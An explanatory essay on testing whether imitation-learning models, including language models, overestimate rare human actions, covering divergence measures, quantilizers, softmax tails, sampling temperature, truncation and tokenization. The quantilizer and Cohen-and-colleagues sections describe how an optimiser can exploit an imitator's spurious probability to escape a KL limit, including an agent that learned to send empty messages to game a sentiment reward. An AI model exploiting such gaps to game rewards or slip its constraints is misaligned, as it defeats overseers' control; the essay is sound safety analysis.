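# Testing whether an imitator's rare-action probabilities match real human behavior

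## What is being compared, and why small probabilities matter

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers train a model on records of human behaviour, such as a driver's steering, chess moves or, for a language model, ordinary text, so that it acts as a person would. The resulting model, called an imitator, assigns some probability to every action open to it, including actions that people almost never take. Most of these tiny probabilities have no consequence, but a one-in-a-million action can actually happen if a system acts billions of times, or if another procedure searches the imitator's possible actions for those with the highest score.

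The test compares two probability distributions. The human distribution, p, gives the true probability p(a | x) that a person takes action a in context x, where the context is everything the person has seen before acting. The imitator's distribution, q, gives the model's probability q(a | x) of taking the same action in that context. An action can be a single word, a complete reply or a robot's next movement, and "a person" usually means someone picked at random from the population that supplied the demonstrations. How rare an action is depends on the context. An action that people take once in 100 million decisions overall may have a probability of one in a hundred in a situation that arises once in a million decisions. When the context is fixed, p(a | x) and q(a | x) can be shortened to p(a) and q(a).

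### Unequal access to the two distributions

Finding out about q is mostly a matter of computing time. A developer can run the imitator on the same context a million times and count. Often counting is unnecessary, because a language model computes a probability for each successive piece of text, and the product of these is the exact probability of the whole reply. (An action like "threatens the customer" is harder, since thousands of different replies would carry it out and someone has to estimate their total.)

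No such lookup exists for p, the human distribution. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, distinguish two kinds of access to a distribution: a sampling oracle, which returns a random draw, and an evaluation oracle, which takes any outcome and returns its exact probability. To decide whether an unknown distribution over n outcomes equals a given one, a tester with only samples needs a number of draws that grows with the square root of n, while a tester who can also look up the unknown distribution's probabilities needs a number that does not depend on n. We have both oracles for an imitator. For people we have only an approximate sampling oracle, since nobody can put a person back into exactly the same situation and draw again. Knowing q exactly does not remove the dependence on n, because the probabilities we would need to look up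 are those of p.

In practice, a finite record of human behaviour stands in for p, and even a large record is too small to capture very rare actions reliably. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a language model fine-tuned to predict what people will do. Its training and evaluation data contain 1,411,750 individual decisions across 36 domains of behaviour and 78 social science experiments. Even if every one of those decisions were an opportunity to take an action with a human probability of 1 in 100 million, the expected number of times it would appear in the record is 0.014. Chiron reduced the error in simulated experimental effects by 82 to 94 percent, but an effect size measures a difference between groups of people, and an action that rare would not detectably change it.

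Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle*, a theoretical study of language-model training, that it is not possible in general to estimate a quantity that contains the unknown p(a) itself, such as KL divergence (defined below). They make an exception for cases where the demonstrator is another neural network whose probabilities the developer can read directly. The developer cannot do this with human demonstrators.

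### Small differences and large ratios

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, written KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) over actions drawn from p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Swapping p and q generally changes its value.

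For rare actions, the overestimation ratio q(a)/p(a) is more informative. It measures how many times as likely the imitator is to take an action as people are. Two imitators, used as examples throughout, show how much this ratio can differ from the other two numbers.

Example (a) concerns one named harmful action, say an office assistant deleting its employer's backups. People do this with probability p = 1 in 100 million, and the imitator does it with probability q = 1 in a million. The imitator takes all other actions in the same relative proportions as people do, so we can treat the example as having two outcomes, the harmful action and anything else.

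In example (b), the imitator equals p except that it puts a share ε = 1 in 10,000 of its probability on spurious actions, which no human takes. This can happen even if nothing went wrong in training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learner with limited data cannot rule out everything that people would never do.

The table compares both with a third imitator, which predicts how people call a coin toss. People call heads exactly half the time, and this imitator calls heads with probability 0.50000099.

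| | Coin call | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.00000099 | 0.00000099 | 0.0001 |
| KL(p‖q), nats | 0.000000000002 | 0.00000094 | 0.0001 |
| KL(q‖p), nats | 0.000000000002 | 0.0000036 | infinite |
| Largest overestimation ratio | 1.000002 | 100 | infinite |

Total variation has the same value for the coin and for example (a), although the coin's error is trivial and the error in example (a) is a factor of 100. KL(p‖q) does differ between them, but it is still under a millionth of a nat in example (a), because it weights each action's log ratio by p(a), so actions that people rarely take contribute very little. Spurious actions have p(a) = 0 and contribute nothing. In example (b), KL(p‖q) therefore reflects only the probability that the real human actions have lost, and equals −ln(1 − ε), or about 0.0001 nats.

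Training also uses this direction. The standard method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the model to maximise the average log-probability of the recorded human actions. This is equivalent to minimising the expected KL divergence from the expert to the learned policy, with the expert first (see the robotics paper *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues warn that a small KL in this direction is typically all that imitation can achieve, and that it guarantees little. In their two-outcome example, people never take some action, the imitator takes it with a small probability, and a third system copies the imitator exactly. KL(people‖imitator) is then tiny and KL(third system‖imitator) is zero, yet KL(third system‖people) is infinite.

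KL is only the mean of the log ratio, so one might use the maximum instead. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats both as members of one family, the Rényi divergences: order 1 is KL, and order infinity is the log of the largest ratio between the two distributions. With q first, the order-infinity divergence is the log of the largest ratio by which q overestimates a probability. Unlike KL, it chains safely, because the largest ratios multiply.

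### What optimisation does to an overestimated action

Scale alone makes the error in example (a) visible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can behave safely throughout a small beta test and then produce dangerous output when it handles billions of requests. Over a billion decisions, the imitator in example (a) would take the harmful action about 1,000 times, while people would take it about 10 times. Selection can expose the error over far fewer decisions, and the quantilizer is the clearest case.

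A quantilizer is a system that samples from the best-scoring fraction α of a trusted base distribution instead of taking the single best-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 for cases where the score leaves out something its designers care about, so the top-scoring action may well be a bad one. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the procedure. The quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to α, and discards the rest. It then divides the kept probabilities by α so that they sum to one. (An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability needed to reach α.) No action's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/α. If costs are never negative, the same limit applies to the expected cost. *New paper* (2015), an announcement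 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the limit as 10 times the base's expected cost for α = 0.1 and 100 times for α = 0.01.

That guarantee is relative to the base distribution. Designers would like the base to be p, but nobody can write p down. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the natural substitute, a generative model trained on human actions. The base is then q, so the quantilizer can take an action up to (1/α) × q(a)/p(a) times as often as people do.

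With α = 0.001, the probability of the harmful action in example (a) can rise to 1 in 1,000. If the imitator matched human behavior exactly, the maximum would be 1 in 100,000. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day could therefore take the harmful action about once a day instead of about once every 100 days. The probability reaches these maximums only if the harmful action scores in the top thousandth, but quantilizers are meant for cases where the score ranks harmful actions highly.

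In example (b), the imitator gives the spurious actions a total probability of 1 in 10,000. If they all score well, they can make up a tenth of the output at α = 0.001 and all of it at α = 0.0001. A cruder procedure, drawing 1,000 actions from the imitator and keeping the best, gives nearly the same result as α = 0.001. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 is spurious is 9.5 percent, and if spurious actions always score highest, one is selected that often.

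The cost guarantee fails here as well. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee assumes designers may forget to write some failure into the score, but should not leave out mistakes that they themselves often make. The demonstrations therefore limit the hidden cost of ordinary human actions, but not of actions outside the demonstrations. Carey states the corresponding theorem that if a strategy gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the demonstration distribution, its worst-case performance has no lower bound. A quantilizer built on the imitator of example (b) may be such a strategy with respect to p, even though it stays within its 1/α limit with respect to q.

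Other ways of tying an optimiser to an imitator have the same weakness. Language model training often uses a penalty or limit on KL(optimised system‖imitator). Conditioning the imitator on a set of actions with total base probability β moves all of the output onto that set, and van Erven and Harremoës show that the resulting divergence is exactly ln(1/β) nats. For the spurious actions of example (b), this is ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Cohen and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a limit of 10 nats per conversation, which would let a system abandon human behaviour altogether. A limit on total variation is worse still, because it lets an optimiser move a fixed amount of probability onto the best-scoring action, however improbable that action was. A limit of 0.01 would let the harmful action in example (a) go from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100. Cohen and colleagues show that this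 problem remains even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted humans.

Underestimates are less dangerous. If q is 100 times too low for a harmful action, the quantilizer takes that action less often than allowed. If q is too low for a useful action, the system loses some ability, and the loss can be serious. Chen and colleagues prove that drawing N answers and keeping the best succeeds only if the model's probabilities are rarely lower than the target distribution's by a factor of N or more. But someone who needs the useful action will probably notice that it is missing, while an overestimate for a harmful action goes unnoticed until the action is selected.

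### Three questions

Whether an imitator matches people on rare actions is really three questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open.

In example (a), the question is whether the probability of a single named action is right. Answering it means comparing two numbers, one of which the developer can usually compute or estimate, but someone must have thought of the action beforehand. In example (b), the spurious probability might be spread over a million different actions at 1 in 10 billion each. Nobody would list them, and each would look negligible on its own.

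A different question is whether the imitator puts the right total probability on actions that do not appear in the human record. The right total is above zero, because people keep doing things they have not done before. Statisticians call the total human probability of everything absent from a sample the sample's missing mass. Suppose the missing mass is 3 in 10,000. The imitator of example (b) would put about 4 in 10,000 outside the record, and the excess would reveal its error. But another imitator could match the missing mass exactly while putting all of that probability on things no person would do. The error in example (a), about 1 in a million, would be too small to notice in a total of this size.

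The last question is whether the whole distribution is right. The answer depends on the measure, and by total variation both running examples are nearly perfect. The demanding version requires every overestimation ratio to stay below some bound r. Then neither a named action nor any total could be more than r times too likely, which would also settle the other two questions as far as overestimation, the dangerous kind of error, is concerned. But no finite sample of human behaviour can establish that the bound holds without assumptions about what people do outside the sample.

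## How an imitator comes to give probability to actions no human takes

The imitator in example (b) matches people except that it puts 1 in 10,000 of its probability on spurious actions. An ordinary language model can reach that figure without a bug or bad data. Some of the probability comes from the model's output formula, and some from the way any careful learner treats situations it has not seen. Operators' sampling settings can then multiply this probability.

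### Softmax outputs are never zero

A language model builds an action out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Splitting text into tokens creates some stray probability of its own.) At each step the network computes a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. An exponential is always positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets a positive probability at every step, even if it would be absurd in context.

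Suppose that at each step there are 50,000 tokens no person would write, and the model gives each a probability of 2 in a trillion. Their combined probability is then 1 in 10 million per step, so about 1 in 10,000 actions of 1,000 tokens will contain a token no person would have written there. The model in this example is already well trained, since a probability of 2 in a trillion requires a logit about 27 below that of a token the model is nearly sure of.

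Further training does little to shrink the total probability on absent tokens. Under behavioural cloning, the gradient that lowers an absent token's logit equals the token's current probability, which is 2 in a trillion. Removing the total entirely would reduce the average loss by only about 0.0001 nats per action. But *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that the loss on an observed word is −log q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. A model that cannot identify exactly which words are impossible therefore minimises its expected loss by leaving a little probability on all of them.

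The output layer also forces some errors. It computes the logits by multiplying the hidden state, a list of d numbers, by a fixed matrix with one row per token, and d is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. The model's log-probabilities across many contexts therefore form a table of rank at most d + 1, meaning that at most d + 1 of its columns are linearly independent. If the true table has a higher rank, the model can only approximate it, however long it trains. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) treats this "softmax bottleneck" as one likely source, among many, of overestimated token probabilities.

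A stray token also changes the context for everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. They mix in a small uniform probability for every word, and the model's text is locally coherent until it draws a word that never followed the previous four in training. From then on the model has no counts for the contexts it is in, and it produces nonsense. Neural networks generalise much better than 5-gram models, but they also have to assign probabilities in contexts unlike any in their training data.

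### Hedging in new situations

Cohen and colleagues analyse what an ideal learner would do in such contexts. Their imitator is a Bayesian predictor that starts with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and increases the weight of candidates that predict the recorded actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. They study the version called Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal in which the candidates are all possible prediction programs and a program n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

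Their Theorem 1 is about what this imitator predicts after an event E that has never happened before. For any program s that predicts the demonstrator, there is a second program, s′, that runs s until E happens and then searches for actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. s′ is Δ bits longer than s, where Δ covers the description of E, the reward function and the target value, plus a small constant. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. Because E has not happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and the human data does not change their relative weights. Since every candidate program has such a counterpart, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight goes to the hypothesis that the humans will start maximising reward once E occurs. If Δ were 20 bits, that share would be about 1 in a million.

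An optimiser can exploit this share. If it maximises reward after E, its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits over its remaining lifetime, whatever the real humans would have done. It can also imitate people without adding to that divergence until some simple unprecedented event occurs. More human data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have now happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

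An imitator can give probability to an action people never take even when KL(people‖imitator) is small, as Cohen and colleagues' two-outcome example has already shown. In their proof, the imitator gives that action probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1, so KL(people‖imitator) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But if a system copies the imitator, KL(system‖people) is infinite however small ε is.

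Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem doesn't give a value of Δ for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a nearly state-of-the-art open model at the time. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for each student reply. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

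With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty exchanges into the transcript. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns, because the base model assigns a higher probability to empty lines once the transcript contains several of them. When the researchers doubled the conversation length without changing the budget, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

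Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data has a teacher who keeps meeting remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates this behaviour, but they did not count the conversations, so their claim about p is a guess. The experiment also tests only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can steer an imitator into a simple behaviour that people rarely show, with little KL divergence from the imitator. The theorem's argument relies on behaviour being simple because it earns the most reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

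Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator, which does not average its candidates but gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported candidate gives it. If the true human distribution is among those candidates, then q(a) ≤ p(a) for every action, and no overestimation ratio can exceed 1. The probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. The sum of the cubes of these asking probabilities stays finite over infinite time, so the imitator asks less and less often. This would solve the problem of spurious actions, but Cohen and colleagues give no practical way to compute such an imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

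The hedging argument applies to any kind of action. For statements of fact, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) links a similar error to the share of facts missing from the training data.

### Sampling temperature

Even a perfect imitator can overestimate rare actions if its operator changes the sampling temperature. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales:

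q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of the raised values, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the imitator has learned these exactly. At T = 1.5 the raised values are 0.932, 0.214 and 0.010, and Z is 1.156.

| Human probability (T = 1) | At T = 0.7 | At T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.9% | 80.6% |
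| 9.9% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.86% |

The rarest action becomes almost nine times as likely as it is among people. The distortion is greater for rarer actions. When another action is nearly certain, an action with a probability of 1 in a million rises to about 1 in 10,000. The tokens with a probability of 2 in a trillion each rise to about 16 in a billion. If one sensible token holds nearly all the remaining probability at each step, the share of 1,000-token actions that contain a stray token rises from 0.01 percent to about 55 percent.

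Usual settings are lower than this. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, finds that the defaults of model vendors and inference software cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. Temperatures in that range either leave the probability of rare actions unchanged or reduce it, which suppresses real rare actions as well as spurious ones. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points between 0.7 and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The loss came from responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not from more wrong answers. In a labelled sample, every Llama-3.1 response that hit the limit at 1.3 was degenerate text. The other seven models lost at most 10 points. These are chat models and not pure imitators, but the results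 show that a modest rise in temperature can quickly bring out low-probability outputs, and that the effect varies greatly between models.

### Experiments in which the true probabilities are known

These mechanisms suggest that a trained model will give too much probability to strings nobody would write, and so too little to some that people do write. Human text cannot confirm this directly, because its true probabilities are unknown. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) therefore replaces the humans with a language model, whose probabilities can be computed.

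They first trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web. The sentences it generates at a temperature of 0.85 make up an artificial language in which they can compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained GPT-2 networks of different sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network, from scratch on a million of these sentences. They drew 500,000 fresh sentences and compared the probability each new model gave each sentence with the true one. Their measure of error, log q − log p, is the logarithm of the overestimation ratio.

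The new models underestimated most of the fresh sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of log q − log p over sentences drawn from p is −KL(p‖q), which is negative for any imperfect model. The informative results are that the error grew with rarity and that it persisted. After about five passes through the training data, a medium GPT-2 gave the training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, whether common or rare, while the error on fresh sentences remained. Sentences in the training data are therefore a misleading test of rare-action probabilities.

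LeBrun and colleagues next gave their models 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. The error shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the distribution. It also remained when they started from pretrained GPT-2 models, and when they used a pretrained model as the true distribution. Errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token added up over the sentence.

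The researchers found the missing probability in altered sentences, not common ones. They applied up to 30 random edits to each of the 500,000 test sentences, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million sentences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few edits, but it increasingly overestimated them as the number of edits grew, even when the altered sentence was exactly as improbable under the true distribution as a genuine rare sentence that the model underestimated. It also overestimated strings of random tokens. Two sentences can therefore have the same tiny true probability but errors in opposite directions, depending on whether they look like something the source would produce.

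These results show where the overestimates are but not how often they would matter. The researchers supplied the edited sentences, so finding out how often a model produces such strings would require sampling from the model.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to human data. LeBrun and colleagues do not know how their artificial language differs in structure from a natural one. They suspect that it is less structured, which probably made the task easier. The learners were also often the same kind of network as the source, which no model of human behaviour can be. When the researchers varied the temperature of the source from 0.70 to 1.15, the errors were worst for the most predictable language. The distortion could therefore be larger than in the experiment where people's behaviour is highly regular. The direction of the errors seems more likely to hold for human data than their size,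 since the models were small and 30 million sentences is very little text by current standards.

*Transparency at the Source* (2023) uses a very large probabilistic grammar derived from parsed natural text. A GPT-2-style model trained on sentences from this grammar assigned them log-probabilities that correlated significantly with the true ones. This is encouraging about what such models learn, but it was a rank correlation, so it would not change if the model multiplied the probability of every rare sentence by 100 and kept the order the same. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes the same study as a chapter, cautions that performance on a toy domain does not necessarily transfer to natural language.

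### What truncation removes

The usual remedy for stray tokens is a truncation rule, which sets the probabilities of the least probable tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to cut off the "unreliable tail". Min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

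To explain why truncation works, Hewitt and colleagues treat the model's distribution as a mixture, λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (smoothing distribution), where the smoothing part is close to uniform over the vocabulary. Truncation is then "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the words that have some true probability. In a vocabulary of 50,000, if smoothing makes up at most 20 percent of the mixture and is exactly uniform, an impossible word can have a probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or 4 in a million. A cutoff just above that would remove every impossible word, but also any possible word below it. Because true probabilities can be arbitrarily small, no cutoff is certain to keep every possible word.

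Finlayson and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assuming uniform smoothing. If the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, it gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. At most 1 − e^(−δ) of the total probability can then go to the wrong tokens, so a cutoff at 1 − e^(−δ) removes every token with a true probability of zero. But for δ = 0.1 the cutoff is 9.5 percent, which would delete most of what people say. For a cutoff of 0.0003, which is in the range that Hewitt and colleagues use, the model could not underestimate any token's probability by more than 0.03 percent of its true value. This is hard to reconcile with the underestimation that LeBrun and colleagues found.

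Truncation rules exclude much real behaviour. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues propose a fixed minimum probability instead (epsilon-sampling), or one that falls when many continuations are plausible (eta-sampling). Human raters preferred eta-sampling to top-p in 53 percent of comparisons and top-p in 40 percent. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured the losses on human fiction, encyclopedia articles and news, using five open models. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 18 percent of the tokens that people had written, top-p at 0.9 excluded 8 percent, and probability floors excluded 4 to 5 percent. If each token had an independent 4 percent chance of exclusion, only about 2 in 100 human passages of 100 tokens would remain possible. More would remain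 possible if exclusions cluster, as they may.

The same measurements allow a rare check of the tail against real human text. Each rule excluded about the same share of human tokens as of the model's probability. With k = 50, for instance, the rule excluded 8.1 percent of human tokens and 8 percent of the model's probability. The total probability in the models' tails is therefore about right, to within a percentage point or two. That precision is far too coarse to detect spurious probability of 1 in 10,000, and a tail of the right size can still contain the wrong tokens.

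Truncation is especially likely to remove rare names and subjects. Hewitt and colleagues warn that it could leave models unable to talk about topics that are already rare, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) concedes that aggressive truncation by any method may filter out a correct token whose probability looks like noise. A cutoff also cannot keep a real token while removing a spurious one that the model ranks above it. Finlayson and colleagues try to separate such pairs by using the output matrix to identify tokens that could have a true probability of zero given the softmax bottleneck. In their pilot studies, the method compared favourably with others when sampling was close to always taking the top token.

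Truncation also misses some spurious actions. The harmful action in example (a) might consist of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in four and none of them near a usual cutoff. The whole action would then have a probability of about one in a million. With a top-p of 0.95, rescaling can make it up to 1.67 times as likely over the ten steps. There is also no reason to expect all hedging to be spread evenly, as the desmoothing account assumes. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, hedging favours simple behaviours, which may consist entirely of ordinary tokens.

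The choice of truncation rule also changes which distribution is being tested. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran rules in pairs so that each pair produced identical text until a random draw fell between the two cutoffs. When they paired min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95, 73 percent of a small Qwen3 model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems had diverged by 256 tokens, and 93.5 percent had diverged by 1,024. An estimate of q(a) therefore holds only for the temperature and truncation rule used to measure it.

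## Probability created by tokenization

Before a language model is trained, a program called a tokenizer cuts the record of what people did into tokens. The model therefore computes probabilities for token sequences, while the human probability p is the probability of a piece of text or a movement. Comparing them requires converting one into the other, and a careless conversion can make the overestimation ratio wrong by a factor of thousands.

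### One word, several token sequences

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list of rules, so a given string always produces the same token sequence. The training data contains only these standard (or "canonical") sequences, but other sequences can spell the same string. The tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, encodes "Tokens" as [Tok, ens], but [Tok, en, s] spells it too. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 sequences for this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ for their paper's abstract. Because a softmax never outputs zero, the model gives some probability to every sequence that spells a string, and the string's probability is the sum of these probabilities.

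Suppose the office assistant in example (a) deletes the backups by issuing the command "purge", which a toy vocabulary can spell in three ways. Probabilities are in millionths, except in the third column, and the command always ends after the last token shown.

| Token sequence | First token | Second token, given the first | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| [purge] (standard) | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
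| [pur, ge] | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| [p, urge] | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

All three sequences delete the backups, so q is 1 in a million and the overestimation ratio is 100. An evaluator who scores only the standard sequence gets a probability of 0.6 in a million and a ratio of 60. This measurement error leads the evaluator to underestimate how dangerous the assistant is.

The sampler has a separate fault. When this assistant issues the command, 40 percent of the time it uses a token sequence, [pur, ge], that cannot occur in tokenized human text. A test that compared token sequences would count this as a spurious action with an infinite overestimation ratio, even though people do occasionally issue the command.

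### How much probability the other sequences hold

For ordinary English text, the standard sequence usually holds nearly everything. Geh and colleagues estimated the full sum for strings from a question-answering benchmark, and in no case was it meaningfully higher than the standard sequence's probability. They had to estimate because the exact sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. (Sampling makes the estimate feasible, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) is a more recent work on how to do it.)

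In exceptional cases, the standard sequence holds very little of a string's probability. Geh and colleagues found that the standard sequence for "Hypnopaturist" holds only 0.0004 of the string's probability, while [Hyp, no, patu, rist] holds 0.9948. If the standard share for "purge" were that small, the evaluator would report q as 4 in 10 billion, which is one twenty-fifth of the human probability of 1 in 100 million. The evaluator would then conclude that the imitator underestimates an action it actually overestimates by a factor of 100. The share can also be small for longer text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a short Wikipedia passage about an actor, with odd spacing around its punctuation, for which the standard sequence holds 2.7 percent of the probability under GPT-2 and ranks fourth.

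The gap seems to be widest for unusual text. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, made an early case for summing. They trained models on news and scored up to 128 token sequences for each test document. Summing improved perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, by about 0.3 percent on held-out English news and by up to 1.9 percent on abstracts of scientific papers. The improvement compounds with every word, so 1.9 percent becomes a factor of nearly seven in the probability of a 100-word text. Their tokenizer did not use byte-pair encoding, so the figures may not carry over to models that do, but rare actions are more likely to resemble the abstracts than the news.

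A model's own output can contain non-standard token sequences. GPT-2, for instance, sometimes writes " normalized" as " normal" followed by "ized", although the tokenizer would never split the word there. Vieira and colleagues estimated Z, the probability that a complete sample contains no non-standard splits. Their results imply a Z of roughly 35 to 57 percent for three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so about half of all samples from these models contain at least one.

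These samples had no prompt and could be long. With short outputs, the rate depends heavily on the language. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to rephrase, translate or correct short Wikipedia texts. The share of non-standard outputs was 0.2 percent when Llama-3.1-8B rephrased English and 44 percent when Qwen2.5-7B translated into Turkish. Commercial models also produce non-standard outputs. OpenAI does not reveal which tokens GPT-5 mini produces, but it charges by the token. For at least 7 percent of the Turkish and Swahili prompts, the model returned identical texts with different token counts.

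Both findings can be true because Chatzi and colleagues prove that, for the common types of tokenizer, a sequence that has become non-standard generally stays so whatever tokens follow. Even a tiny probability of drawing an invalid token at each step therefore adds up. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, found that ruling out invalid next tokens lowered the loss of two OLMo 2 models by only 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per byte of text. Over 1,000 bytes, that corresponds to about a 19 to 25 percent chance of drawing at least one invalid token.

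A reader can't see a non-standard split in correctly spelled text, but the split can affect what the model writes next because the model conditions on its own tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B models with words split in non-standard ways. The models could usually repeat the word correctly, but they did no better than chance at telling a non-standard split from a real misspelling. The base model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, often continued with nonsense that remained visible in the text, perhaps because the splits led it to imitate sloppy writing.

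### What removing them does

Vieira and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues independently proposed generating only standard sequences. The simplest way is to discard any sample that contains a non-standard split and draw again. This divides the probability of every standard sequence by Z, the total probability the model gave to standard sequences. Vieira and colleagues prove that KL(people‖imitator), measured over token sequences, then falls by exactly −log Z, however good the model is. Another method needs less compute. At each step, it masks every token that would make the sequence non-standard and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This also reduces the divergence, but it somewhat distorts the relative probabilities of the standard sequences.

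Over strings, there is no such guarantee, as Chatzi and colleagues point out. Let s(a) be the share of an action's probability that its standard sequence holds. After redrawing, the action's probability is

q_new(a) = q(a) × s(a) / Z

For "purge", s is 0.6. If Z is 0.5, redrawing raises the probability of the command from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, and the overestimation ratio from 100 to 120. An action whose standard share is below Z becomes less likely. Neither change reflects what people would do. Redrawing helps a tester mainly because each string then has only one possible sequence, so scoring that sequence with the new probabilities gives the right q. It lowers quality only slightly. In German translation, the masked Llama model scored 0.70 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary model.

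### Contexts and actions that end inside a token

A prompt can also force the model into a non-standard token sequence. Hayase and colleagues give OLMo2-1B the prompt "Hello wor", which ends with the token " wor". The natural continuation is "ld", but the model gives it a probability of 0.0005 because it has correctly learned that the tokenizer encodes " world" as a single token, never as " wor" followed by "ld". With the shorter prompt "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03.

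In English, users can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, show that this advice fails for Chinese and program code. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they examined.

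Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition, cut at a word boundary that fell inside a token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15 percent of the Chinese cases, compared with 94 percent when the supplied part ended at a token boundary. The probability it gave the correct next token was also about a thousand times lower. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the researchers suspect this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. Chat systems largely avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. But it can affect code-completion tools and imitators that continue raw text, changing both what they produce and what a tester measures.

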